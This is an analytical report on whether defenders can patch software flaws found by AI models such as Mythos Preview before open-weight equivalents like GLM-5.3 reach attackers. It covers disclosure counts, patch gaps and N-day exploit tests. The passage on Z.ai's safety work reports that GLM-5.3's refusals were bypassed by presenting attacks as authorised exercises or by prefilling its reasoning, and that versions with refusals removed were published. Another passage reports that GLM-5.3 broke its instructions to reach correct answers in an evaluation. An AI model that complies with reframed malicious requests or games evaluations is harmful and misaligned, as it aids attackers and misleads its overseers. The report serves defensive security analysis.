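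An average can hide the same problem if it leaves out the cases that are still open. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. When Anthropic published that figure, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, and nobody could yet know how long the other 455 would take. If the remaining flaws are harder to patch, the average will rise as maintainers fix them.

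How much residual exposure matters depends on what attackers want. A criminal looking for any hospital to extort needs only one that is unprotected. A small exposed share can also be enough inside a single company. If each of a company's 200 machines independently has a 1 per cent chance of lacking a fix, the chance that at least one lacks it is 87 per cent. Unpatched machines tend to cluster in badly run networks, so the figure for a well-run company should be lower. But the calculation shows why, as Commey notes, finding one weak component is different from securing a large and varied set of systems.

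A vaccine can protect people who have not had it. Suppose each patient would infect three other people if nobody were immune. If three quarters of the population have had a vaccine that blocks transmission, and people mix evenly, each patient infects fewer than one other person on average and the outbreak shrinks. The unvaccinated quarter are then much safer than before. A residual exposure of 25 per cent might therefore be tolerable for such a vaccine, but it would be very bad for a software flaw that gives an attacker control of a power company's network.

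### More time or more people

A longer lag helps the single fix in the example because each stage takes a certain time, so the fix gets further. But when there are many flaws at once, the same people have to deal with all of them. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws a month and can fix 300. The backlog grows by 700 a month, to 2,800 after four months and 4,900 after seven. If they fix flaws in the order they arrive, a flaw found at the end of the seventh month waits more than 16 months for its turn.

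The extra three months still help, because the flaws in the backlog were in the software all along and defenders fix 900 more of them between the fourth month and the seventh. But at every point they have fixed only 30 per cent of the flaws they have found, so no lag is long enough for them to catch up while the search continues at that rate. They would need to fix 1,000 a month. If they stopped finding new flaws, a long enough lag would let them catch up. With 3,000 flaws, all found in the first three months, the same team would have 1,800 left to fix after four months, 900 after seven and none after ten.

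Open-source projects face something close to the first case, because volunteers write many of the fixes. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported to such projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. Between those dates, it reported about 650 flaws a month and learned of about 100 patches a month. The patched share doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, while the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

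These figures probably make the maintainers look slower than they are, since Anthropic thinks it misses some patches and many of the reports are recent. The security writer Bruce Schneier objects that outsiders can't check the data. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found something "fishy" about it and criticised the company for withholding details. Findings also wait to be reported. VulnCheck, a security company, calculated that fewer than 10 per cent of Anthropic's findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic writes that some maintainers had asked it to slow down to give them more time to design patches. Slower reporting would ease their load but wouldn't increase the number of flaws they can fix.

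The queue contains false alarms as well as flaws. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) look at an earlier search of the Firefox browser with Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which 22 were vulnerabilities, or about five reports for each real flaw. They assume that an expert needs half an hour to two hours to check each report. At those rates, confirming 1,000 real flaws a month would keep between 16 and 64 people busy full time before anyone wrote a fix. More accurate models reduce this work, and reviewers confirmed about nine in ten of the Mythos Preview findings that they had checked by May. Pesoli and colleagues conclude that the shortage is now of people to review reports and to write and ship fixes, and that cheaper searching does not relieve it.

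Setting priorities reduces the capacity a team needs. If only 100 of the 1,000 flaws found each month are dangerous, a team that can fix 300 a month is large enough, provided it can tell which ones are dangerous. A defence can fail for lack of time or for lack of capacity. Delaying an open-weight release by three months helps a team that needs three more months to finish, but money for more maintainers is likely to do more good for a team that falls further behind every month.

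### Overlapping windows and late defences

Closed models keep improving, so defenders face one window after another. Suppose a new dangerous ability appears every four months, and each one gives defenders a usable window of seven months but needs its own defence, which takes 12 months. The first ability leaves them exposed from month 7 to month 12, the second from month 11 to month 16, and the third from month 15 to month 20. From month 7 onwards they are always exposed to at least one ability. They also have to run three defensive projects at once, which again raises the problem of capacity. If they could cut the defence time to nine months, they would be exposed for two months out of every four.

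Defences that work against more than one model ability are especially valuable, because a company that has them in place has less to do when the next model appears. Anthropic recommends several that do not depend on any one fix arriving in time, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, tightening default settings and keeping detailed logs.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) extends the point to whole societies. It sets no fixed level of ability at which an open-weight release becomes too dangerous, because that depends on how well the society receiving it can absorb the harm at that time. It also recognises that open release may help defenders by giving them direct access to models. Whether the overall risk falls then depends on whether defences improve and spread faster than open-weight models improve and reach attackers.

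A defence that misses its window can still be worth finishing. If *T* is longer than *W*, the exposure lasts for *T* − *W*, so a defence that takes 12 months with a seven-month window leaves five months of exposure. If defenders abandon it because it will be late, the exposure lasts as long as the old systems stay in use, since nobody can recall the open-weight model.

Speeding up a late defence or slightly extending the lag shortens the exposure, and the benefit can be large. If an attack has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in each month of exposure, the chance of at least one success is 10 per cent over two months, 23 per cent over five months and 84 per cent over three years. For a fix that people install gradually, *T* varies between systems. In the worked example, if all systems eventually get the fix, a four-month lag leaves the average system exposed for a little over two months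 after attackers are ready, and a seven-month lag leaves it exposed for about half a month.

These sums assume that attacks are spread evenly over time. Attackers who know that a fix is coming may hurry to attack before it arrives, which would make the early months of exposure the most dangerous. A late defence is also worth less against harm that can't be undone. A hospital that fixes a flaw in the fifth month prevents later break-ins, but it can't take back patient records that a thief copied in the first month.

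## Finding and fixing software flaws: April to August 2026

In April 2026 the partners in Project Glasswing began using Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws, hoping to fix them before attackers had a similar model. About 28 August, after its two-week delay, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find flaws. The 143 days from 7 April to 28 August are the closest we have so far to a real test of the adaptation buffer, and Anthropic's public counts give a rough measure of the work's progress.

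It is a fair test only if GLM-5.3 gave attackers about what the partners had received in April.

### Had the window closed?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because the model could exploit the flaws it found. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those blocks into a complete attack.

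Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On ExploitBench, the test built from flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Chance could easily produce a difference of six. On a second, internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed at all of those tasks.

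Researchers at Anthropic also tried GLM-5.3 on real software. In about a day, and with less than an hour of human attention, the model found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could let a malicious web page read any file on a visitor's computer. The researchers found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and network devices too. Glasswing had been running for months by then, so it had clearly not found every serious flaw in widely used software.

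Z.ai's safety work did little to keep these abilities from attackers. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that the company added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. In Anthropic's simulated tests, GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request. It complied 64 per cent of the time when the tester described the attack as an authorised security exercise, and 92 per cent of the time when the tester wrote the start of the model's reasoning for it. A version with its refusals removed complied every time, and Kumari reports that several developers published such versions within days of the release. The time needed to put a released model to use, *u*, may therefore be only a few days for an attacker who already has a target and enough hardware.

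Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It competes with Z.ai, sells closed models, and uses the results to argue that governments should test such models independently. But it is also admitting that anyone can now download a near match for a model it had thought too dangerous to release. It says its findings broadly agree with an assessment that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published on 17 September.

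Some evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 still trailed. In Z.ai's own tests it scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench against 78.0 for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, and these percentages are evidently scored differently from Anthropic's count of complete exploits. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag would put GLM-5.3 level with the best American models of late April, just after the Mythos Preview announcement. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months, which would mean that open-weight models had not yet matched Mythos Preview in August.

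The scores also need care because a benchmark that misses cheating will overstate a model's skill. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks, but that in a separate evaluation it broke its instructions to reach correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

Open-weight models may have caught up much sooner at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, describes tests by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Anthropic's model at detecting flaws. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 ten weeks after the Glasswing announcement. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers could already find many of the same flaws without a model like Mythos.

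By the end of August, attackers could probably build exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview, and they could search for flaws with an open-weight model well before then. An open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in less than five months, which weakens the case for expecting defenders to have more than a year after a sudden jump in capability.

### From a suspected flaw to a released fix

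A zero-day is a flaw that a program's maintainers, the people who look after its code, do not yet know about and so have not fixed. Before users can get a fix, someone has to find the flaw, check it, report it and repair it.

By May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. These scans produce candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as all distinct crashes and suspected flaws that its models report, before anyone checks them. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce a candidate. If the problem is real, the reviewers assess how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists, and write a private report for the maintainers.

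The maintainers have to confirm the flaw themselves, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it. They may also publish an advisory, a public notice telling users to update. Most advisories carry a CVE number, which is an identifier from a shared public catalogue, or a similar identifier from the code-hosting site GitHub. Coopersmith noted that 88 of the 97 fixes Anthropic knew of on 22 May had an advisory.

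Some maintainers ask Anthropic for its findings without waiting for the outside check. They hear of flaws sooner but have to weed out the false alarms themselves. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without the outside check.

Finders and maintainers usually work to a 90-day deadline, after which the finder may publish the flaw whether or not a fix exists. The deadline puts pressure on maintainers not to delay, and secrecy until then protects users. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) follows this convention but allows another 14 days for maintainers who are making progress. If attackers are already using a critical flaw, Anthropic aims for a fix or a workaround within seven days. If the maintainers do not answer within 30 days, Anthropic brings in an outside coordinator. Once a fix is out, it generally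 waits another 45 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

These periods are long compared with the window. If Anthropic had reported a flaw on 7 April and the maintainers had released a fix on the ninetieth day, the details would have followed 45 days later, on 20 August, eight days before GLM-5.3's release. But Anthropic could not report every flaw on the first day, and for any that it reported after 30 May, the 90 days had not run out when the weights became available.

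### How far the work got

| Date | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| 26 August | 26,153 | about 2,500 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The August figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity, who works at VulnCheck, analysed what appears to be Anthropic's update of 26 August, two days before the end of the window. The number of reports in the August row is an estimate from Anthropic's ledger, a public list with one entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. "Patched" means that the maintainers have released a fix, though many users may not have installed it.

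Patches are better measured as a share of reports, since those are the cases in which maintainers had a chance to act. A share of candidates would be misleading, because nobody had checked most of them. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six, and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real.

The first reason Anthropic gave in May for the low number of patches was that it was still early in the 90-day period, and it expected many more soon. By 20 August the 90 days had passed for all 1,596 reports it had sent by 22 May. Even if all 421 patches in the August count were for those reports, only 26 per cent of the reports had a known fix. At least some of the rest were duplicates or false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't hear of every fix, but most reports seem to have passed the conventional deadline without a patch.

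In May, Anthropic separately estimated that about 3,900 of Mythos Preview's open-source findings would prove serious. The model had rated 6,202 as high or critical, and reviewers who checked 1,752 of those agreed with the rating for 62 per cent. Maintainers had patched 75 of these 3,900, or about 2 per cent, 45 days after the announcement.

Many flaws were delayed before they reached maintainers. In May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws and had another 827 that reviewers had confirmed but it had not yet reported. Its disclosure dashboard still mentioned a backlog of confirmed but unreported flaws in November, which the company attributed to limited capacity. By then, however, the largest drop in numbers came after flaws were reported. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports but patched only 629, so the delay was mainly in deciding what to fix and fixing it.

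Sending more reports did not noticeably speed up the fixes. Between May and late August, Anthropic sent about 10 reports a day, and maintainers released three to four patches a day. From then until November, it sent about 37 reports a day, and maintainers still released about three patches a day. Patches take time to follow reports, so some may still be to come, but the figures fit a shortage of capacity better than a shortage of time.

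### Doubts about the figures

Outsiders have found several problems in Anthropic's data. The first is that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, appears to overstate how serious flaws are. Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. The outside firms' figure of 62 per cent also suggests that Claude's ratings are too high. Overstated ratings do practical harm because overworked maintainers need them to decide what to fix first.

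Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that more than nine in ten findings are real. In August the ledger had 247 entries marked as withdrawn or duplicate and 202 marked as fixed. He cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of the five findings Stenberg received from Mythos, three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability.

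Anthropic's definitions partly resolve this, although they do not mention Garrity. An entry can count as withdrawn because someone edited its details and gave it a new entry, so many of the withdrawals may not be false alarms. But the same definitions show that the 94 per cent figure means less than it seems to. It includes duplicates, as well as real bugs that maintainers are unlikely ever to fix, such as those in code attackers can't normally reach. It also covers only findings that the outside firms have reviewed, and most reports now reach maintainers without that review. In November Anthropic lowered its count of reports because it found many duplicates.

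The totals don't match either. In August Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 patches and its ledger 202, a gap that none of the definitions explains. The main ledger listed 82 CVEs and the separate CVE list 70, and there was a similar mismatch for GitHub advisories. Garrity suspects that Anthropic compiled the ledger with the help of AI and did not review it enough. The gap in patches doesn't much affect the question of whether the window was long enough, because most of the reports sent by 22 May had not led to a fix on either count. At most 26 per cent had if the true number is 421, and at most 13 per cent if it is 202.

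Public records of software flaws lag behind their discovery. In April VulnCheck could find only 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers, and just one explicitly to Glasswing. Such low counts were to be expected under a 90-day disclosure convention, and they were a poor measure of how many flaws the partners had found. Bruce Schneier complained in June that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for its results, which was fair given the lag in public records. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. The evidence that Epoch AI reviewed gives him some support on finding flaws, but not on building exploits.

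Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck had earlier described how the start-up AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. These cases make Anthropic's contribution look smaller, and they also show that separate searches of the same code turn up the same flaws. If AISLE could find a flaw that was waiting in Anthropic's queue, an attacker with a similar tool probably could too.

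### When the owner fixes its own code

Organisations that searched and repaired their own software got much further. The best documented is Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. In April as a whole, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. By late August, all the open-source projects that had received reports from Anthropic had together released 421 patches.

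Firefox is open source, so the difference cannot be due to the licence. Mozilla has paid staff, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. It had also built most of the system it uses to find and fix flaws before it received Mythos Preview, so it only had to swap in the new model. In February, Anthropic had sent Mozilla a first batch of flaws found with Opus 4.6. After fixing those, Mozilla built the system, which runs many copies of a model at once, each searching a single file. The model has to write a test that makes the browser fail, and the system discards suspected flaws that it cannot reproduce. It also removes duplicates, assigns the work and tracks each fix until its release.

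Mozilla also saves time by not building an exploit for each flaw before deciding how serious it is. If a web page can cause certain kinds of memory error through normal use, the engineers treat the flaw as dangerous and fix it. Its 180 high-severity flaws therefore don't necessarily amount to 180 ways to take over a computer. Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the machine, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out.

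An older defence also helped. Researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript builds its objects. Mozilla had responded by locking prototypes by default instead of fixing each case. It later saw in its logs that the models had tried this route many times and failed.

Mozilla says that it has not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws and that the people involved have worked long days. Nobody knows whether it could keep up April's pace for a year.

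By 22 May, the partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic gives no total for fixes, but it does mention signs that they were following. The security company Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Oracle was repairing its products several times faster than before.

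Companies could also find and fix flaws without Mythos Preview. In May Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that lets companies scan their own code with publicly available models. In three weeks its customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Over a similar length of time, the open-source projects released about 70 patches in response to Anthropic's reports. Anthropic says this is mostly because companies can fix their own code directly, while flaws in someone else's open-source code usually have to be reported privately to volunteers. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the 2,100 figure, and many of the flaws may have been minor.

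Public records of flaws show a similar surge among large software makers. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs published by 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux project. Before the Mythos Preview announcement, the most these organisations had published in a single month was about 490. They published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Software makers usually publish a flaw together with its fix, so this rise is probably the best sign that the industry was fixing far more flaws than before. Epoch notes that some of the rise may reflect greater interest in looking for bugs. OpenAI had also launched an effort to secure important software with its models, so the rise can't be attributed entirely to Glasswing.

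Much work may have remained even after this surge. The two months' total of about 4,050 serious flaws is well under half of the 10,000 that Glasswing's partners said they had found by 22 May. The comparison is rough because Epoch's 21 organisations are not the same as the partners, and companies often don't publish flaws in systems that only they run.

### What gets fixed in 3, 7 and 18 months

A software maker with its own security engineers can search its main products, fix several hundred flaws and begin another search within three months. Mozilla finished its first round in about one month. With more time, such a company could search more of its code, and in 18 months it could also replace weak designs, as Mozilla did with the JavaScript templates.

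Open-source projects that depend on volunteers get much less done. They had probably released about 250 patches by 7 July, three months after the Glasswing announcement, going by a straight line between the May and August counts. Maintainers conventionally have 90 days to fix a flaw once it is reported, so three months leaves no time for the checking that comes before the report.

The seven-month window would have closed on 7 November, five days after the latest count. Maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so the residual exposure at this stage was about 88 per cent. This figure does not account for whether users had installed the fixes. Some of the reports were only days old, and some concerned minor flaws.

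An 18-month window would end in October 2027. If maintainers keep releasing about 100 patches a month, they will have released about 1,700 by then, a third of the number Anthropic had reported by November 2026.

The most dangerous flaws can still be fixed in time if people can identify them. Among serious flaws patched by May, patches took about two weeks on average after maintainers received the report, so even a three-month window is long enough if the report arrives in the first two months. But maintainers agree with only about half of Claude's high and critical ratings, and they have to read each report to judge its rating.

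## Getting fixes installed

A fix protects a computer only once it is installed and running. Until then the flaw is an N-day, meaning one that the software's maintainers have disclosed or fixed but that remains open on systems without the fix. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and its installation on a given system. It lasts a few days or weeks for some browsers, and may never end on machines that nobody maintains.

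Unrepaired flaws were already a serious problem before Mythos Preview. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 31 per cent of breaches start with a software flaw, more than start with stolen passwords.

### From a finished fix to a restart

Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, describes what happens after a developer writes a patch. She works for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software. The software maker first tests that the patch closes the flaw and breaks nothing else, sometimes by releasing it to a small group of users. Some updates then need another company's approval. Mobile networks, for example, check certain phone updates. The maker then delivers the update and the device installs it, but may keep running the old version until someone restarts it.

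When a flaw is urgent, makers can usually assess it and write the patch quickly, and their partners normally allow exceptions for emergencies. According to Silvanovich, testing and delivery are what limit most makers' speed. A faulty update can leave a phone unable to work or even to receive the next update, and its owner then has to take it back for repair. A broken app is easier to fix, because the user can install the next version from an app store. Makers therefore tend to send an update to a few users first and check for problems before sending it to the rest. Rushing can also make people less willing to update, since those who have had trouble with one security update are less likely to install the next.

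The delivery system adds delays. Many devices check for updates at fixed intervals, so a device that checks once a day can get a fix a day late even if everything else works. Silvanovich also mentions slow or expensive internet connections and people who put off restarting.

### Browsers and office computers

Firefox is close to the best case. It downloads updates in the background, needs only a browser restart to install them, and gets urgent fixes outside the normal schedule. But Firefox's code is public, so outsiders can see a fix before Mozilla releases it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, covers 18 security fixes that Mozilla shipped in February and March 2026. The median time from the public code change to the release was 19 days, during which users could not install the fix.

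Mozilla has since shortened the wait. By June it was releasing its small updates between major versions roughly weekly instead of monthly. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Firefox has also followed a faster release cycle since September. If fixes become visible at random times and go out with the next weekly update, they wait three and a half days on average. Testing makes the real wait longer. Browsers still need several days of it before a release, according to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on Mozilla's plans.

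Microsoft releases most Windows fixes together on the second Tuesday of each month, but makes exceptions for the most critical flaws and those already under attack. Many organisations use Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that sends updates to office computers in stages. Xiao and colleagues write that Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of an organisation's computers, and forces a restart on day 11. They think this is faster than most patching.

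Managed Windows computers may therefore have had a shorter patch gap than Firefox did in early 2026, although their fixes are not necessarily quicker. A finished Windows fix can wait weeks for the monthly release, but outsiders cannot examine it until then.

### Company networks

The best figures for organisations as a whole cover flaws that attackers have already used, as catalogued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Organisations have more reason to fix these flaws than almost any others, so they probably fix them faster than usual.

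CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports on a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 these organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the catalogue flaws on their systems, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median number of catalogue flaws that an organisation had to fix also rose, from 11 to 16. Multiplying the number of flaws by the share fixed gives about four flaws fixed per organisation in both years. This estimate is rough, because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organisations fixed about as many flaws as before, even though they had more to fix.

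Verizon describes the 43 days as the median time "for a vulnerability to be fully patched by detection". The count apparently starts when an organisation detects the flaw on its systems and ends when it has fixed the last affected machine. Organisations never fully fixed most of the flaws, so the median almost certainly covers only the ones they did. Fewer than half of all the flaws were therefore fully fixed within 43 days.

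Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion records, counts the flaws differently. Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives a median of only nine days from detection to closure. Qualys appears to treat each flaw on each machine as a separate case, which would explain much of the difference, because an organisation has finished only when its last machine is fixed. If a flaw affects ten machines, and each independently has a 65 per cent chance of getting the fix within four weeks, all ten will have it by then in only about 1 per cent of organisations. The true figure should be higher, because one team often updates many machines together.

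Qualys also publishes a survival curve, which shows the share of cases still open each week after CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue. Because the curve includes cases that nobody has closed, it gives more information about the slowest systems than either median does. The week-one figure below comes from CISO Platform's *Verizon DBIR 2026*. The opening figure follows from Abbasi's statement that organisations had fixed 12.1 per cent of cases before CISA listed the flaw.

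| Time since CISA listed the flaw | Cases still open in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Same day | about 88% |
| 7 days | 60 to 70%, even in strong programmes |
| 28 days | 35% |
| Long tail | 9% |

The 9 per cent amounts to about 47 million cases that Abbasi does not expect organisations to close soon under current practices. That share is close to the 10 per cent of systems that never got the fix in the earlier worked example.

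Abbasi argues that faster manual patching can no longer keep up. He also cites Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a "speed of light", a limit on how fast organisations can patch while people have to assess flaws, approve changes and wait for permitted maintenance times. The share of cases still open at 28 days rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025. But the number of cases grew by 78 per cent between those years, and organisations closed about 59 per cent more cases within 28 days, which fits a shortage of capacity better than a fixed speed limit. Qualys sells tools for automating this work, and some of the growth in cases may reflect more machines in its data.

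Tenable, another security company that contributed to Verizon's study, reports in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that in nearly every product category, more than half of the systems with catalogue flaws still lacked a fix. Development tools did worst, followed by software for running virtual machines and for managing computers remotely.

Defences that do not depend on patches can be slow too. CISO Platform reports that only about 23 per cent of organisations had fully fixed missing or poorly protected multi-factor authentication in third-party cloud systems. In the same systems, it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak password practices and excessive access rights. At that pace, a company that started only when a closed model appeared would have fixed less than half of these by the end of a seven-month window.

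Verizon's data covers the year to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that this was before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so those searches can't have caused the slowdown. Organisations entered 2026 with more known flaws than they could fix.

### Equipment that has to keep running

Industrial controllers, medical devices and internet-connected household equipment are harder to update. Xiao and colleagues explain that some can only be changed during fixed maintenance periods, some run software that only the manufacturer may alter, and some are covered by contracts that guarantee they will stay in operation. The researchers do not give measured installation times, and Verizon's figure of 43 days would be a poor substitute because a machine in constant use cannot restart overnight as a hospital's office computers can.

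Infrequent maintenance can delay fixes by months. If a factory stops its equipment once a year and fixes come out at random times, the average fix waits six months and a quarter wait more than nine. If the manufacturer also needs two months to test and approve each fix, the average rises to eight months. Stopping four times a year would cut that to three and a half. The schedules are assumed, but the example suggests that fixes for such equipment can easily take longer to install than to write.

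Some devices never get a fix, for instance because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them, and their owners have to replace or isolate them.

### Why a published fix also helps attackers

A developer repairs a flaw by changing the faulty code, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can narrow down where the flaw was and try to attack computers that still run the old version. Withholding a description of the flaw makes this harder, but the update still contains the change.

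Until recently, few people could do this quickly. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. An organisation that finished installing it in 43 days would have had 16 days to spare. In 2023, the public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used network equipment, took about two weeks. The security company Mandiant studied 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that attackers needed a month or more for 16 of them.

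To see how much models had shortened this work, Xiao and colleagues gave several Anthropic models the 18 Firefox fixes and three attempts at each. To show that it had found the right flaw, a model first had to crash the old version in a way that did not crash the repaired one. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18, the first in about 12 minutes and 13 of them within 40 minutes. It then built working exploits for eight. The fastest took just under an hour from when the model received the fix, and the slowest took roughly 12 hours. Each flaw was timed separately, so someone working on all of them at once could have had all eight exploits within about 12 hours.

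The fix for the first of those eight flaws became public 18 days before Mozilla released Firefox 148, which included it. An attacker with Mythos Preview could therefore have had a working exploit more than two weeks before ordinary users could get the update.

Anthropic's other models were much less successful. Opus 4.8 built two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. But the models were improving quickly at the earlier step of reproducing crashes, from 2 of the 18 flaws with Opus 4.5 to 11 with Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview was also more reliable. In another test, with 50 attempts per flaw, it found the crash every time for seven flaws, compared with one flaw for each of the other two models tested.

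The Firefox test was easier than a real attack in two ways. The models worked on Firefox's JavaScript engine by itself, so they didn't have to escape the browser's sandbox. Xiao and colleagues also gave them the relevant code changes and Mozilla's severity ratings, while an attacker would first have to pick the security fixes out from the other changes.

Windows was a harder test because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Xiao and colleagues used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the central part of the system, that Microsoft fixed in January and February 2026. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of them within six hours, for a total of about $2,200. It turned eight into complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. None of the other models produced a complete exploit. According to Xiao and colleagues, all eight exploits would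 have been ready before any computer on Autopatch's usual schedule had received the fix.

An attacker could use these flaws only if they could already run programs on the computer as an ordinary user. But the results cast doubt on the common practice of deciding what to patch first by how likely each flaw is rated to be exploited. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a complete exploit for one rated "unlikely". A team that postponed the low-rated patches could have left that flaw open.

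### The same race with an open-weight model

In June only Anthropic and the organisations it gave access to could use Mythos Preview. By the end of October Epoch AI had shown that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into exploits too. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, at roughly $1,000 each. A user only had to open a malicious web page for an attack to work.

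Epoch's test was closer to a real attack than Anthropic's. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that GLM-5.3 was given details of a Firefox version and access to the public code changes made since that version. It had to identify the security fixes itself and get past the sandbox. It needed 12 to 48 hours for each of the six releases, which spanned 17 September to 26 October. The first came out about three weeks after Z.ai published the model's weights.

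In every case GLM-5.3 used a sandbox flaw that was not yet public, as well as the published fixes, and had to find that flaw again each time. Mozilla closed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch reported it. The published fixes would not have been enough for the complete attack without such a flaw, so the six successes are weaker evidence than six separate routes through Firefox's defences would be. Thomas, in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, also stresses that Epoch worked in a laboratory and did not attack real users.

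Epoch tried the same thing on Chrome and failed, after spending about $100,000. One success on Firefox cost a hundredth of that, so browsers can differ a lot. People with out-of-date copies of Chrome are still at risk, though. Kumari describes another test by Anthropic, in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two Chrome flaws that were already public. It took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model, and cost $20.40. Anyone who had installed the fixes would have been safe from that exploit.

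### From months to days

The open-weight lag gives defenders time to deal with flaws that are already in their software. Once a model like GLM-5.3 is public, defenders have only hours or days to install each newly published fix before attackers can use the model to build an exploit.

Most organisations would currently install the fix too late. GLM-5.3's slowest success on Firefox took 48 hours, but in Qualys's data at least 60 per cent of cases are still open after a week. Autopatch does not force a restart until nine days after the 48-hour mark. Hardly any equipment that stops for maintenance once a year would have received the fix by then.

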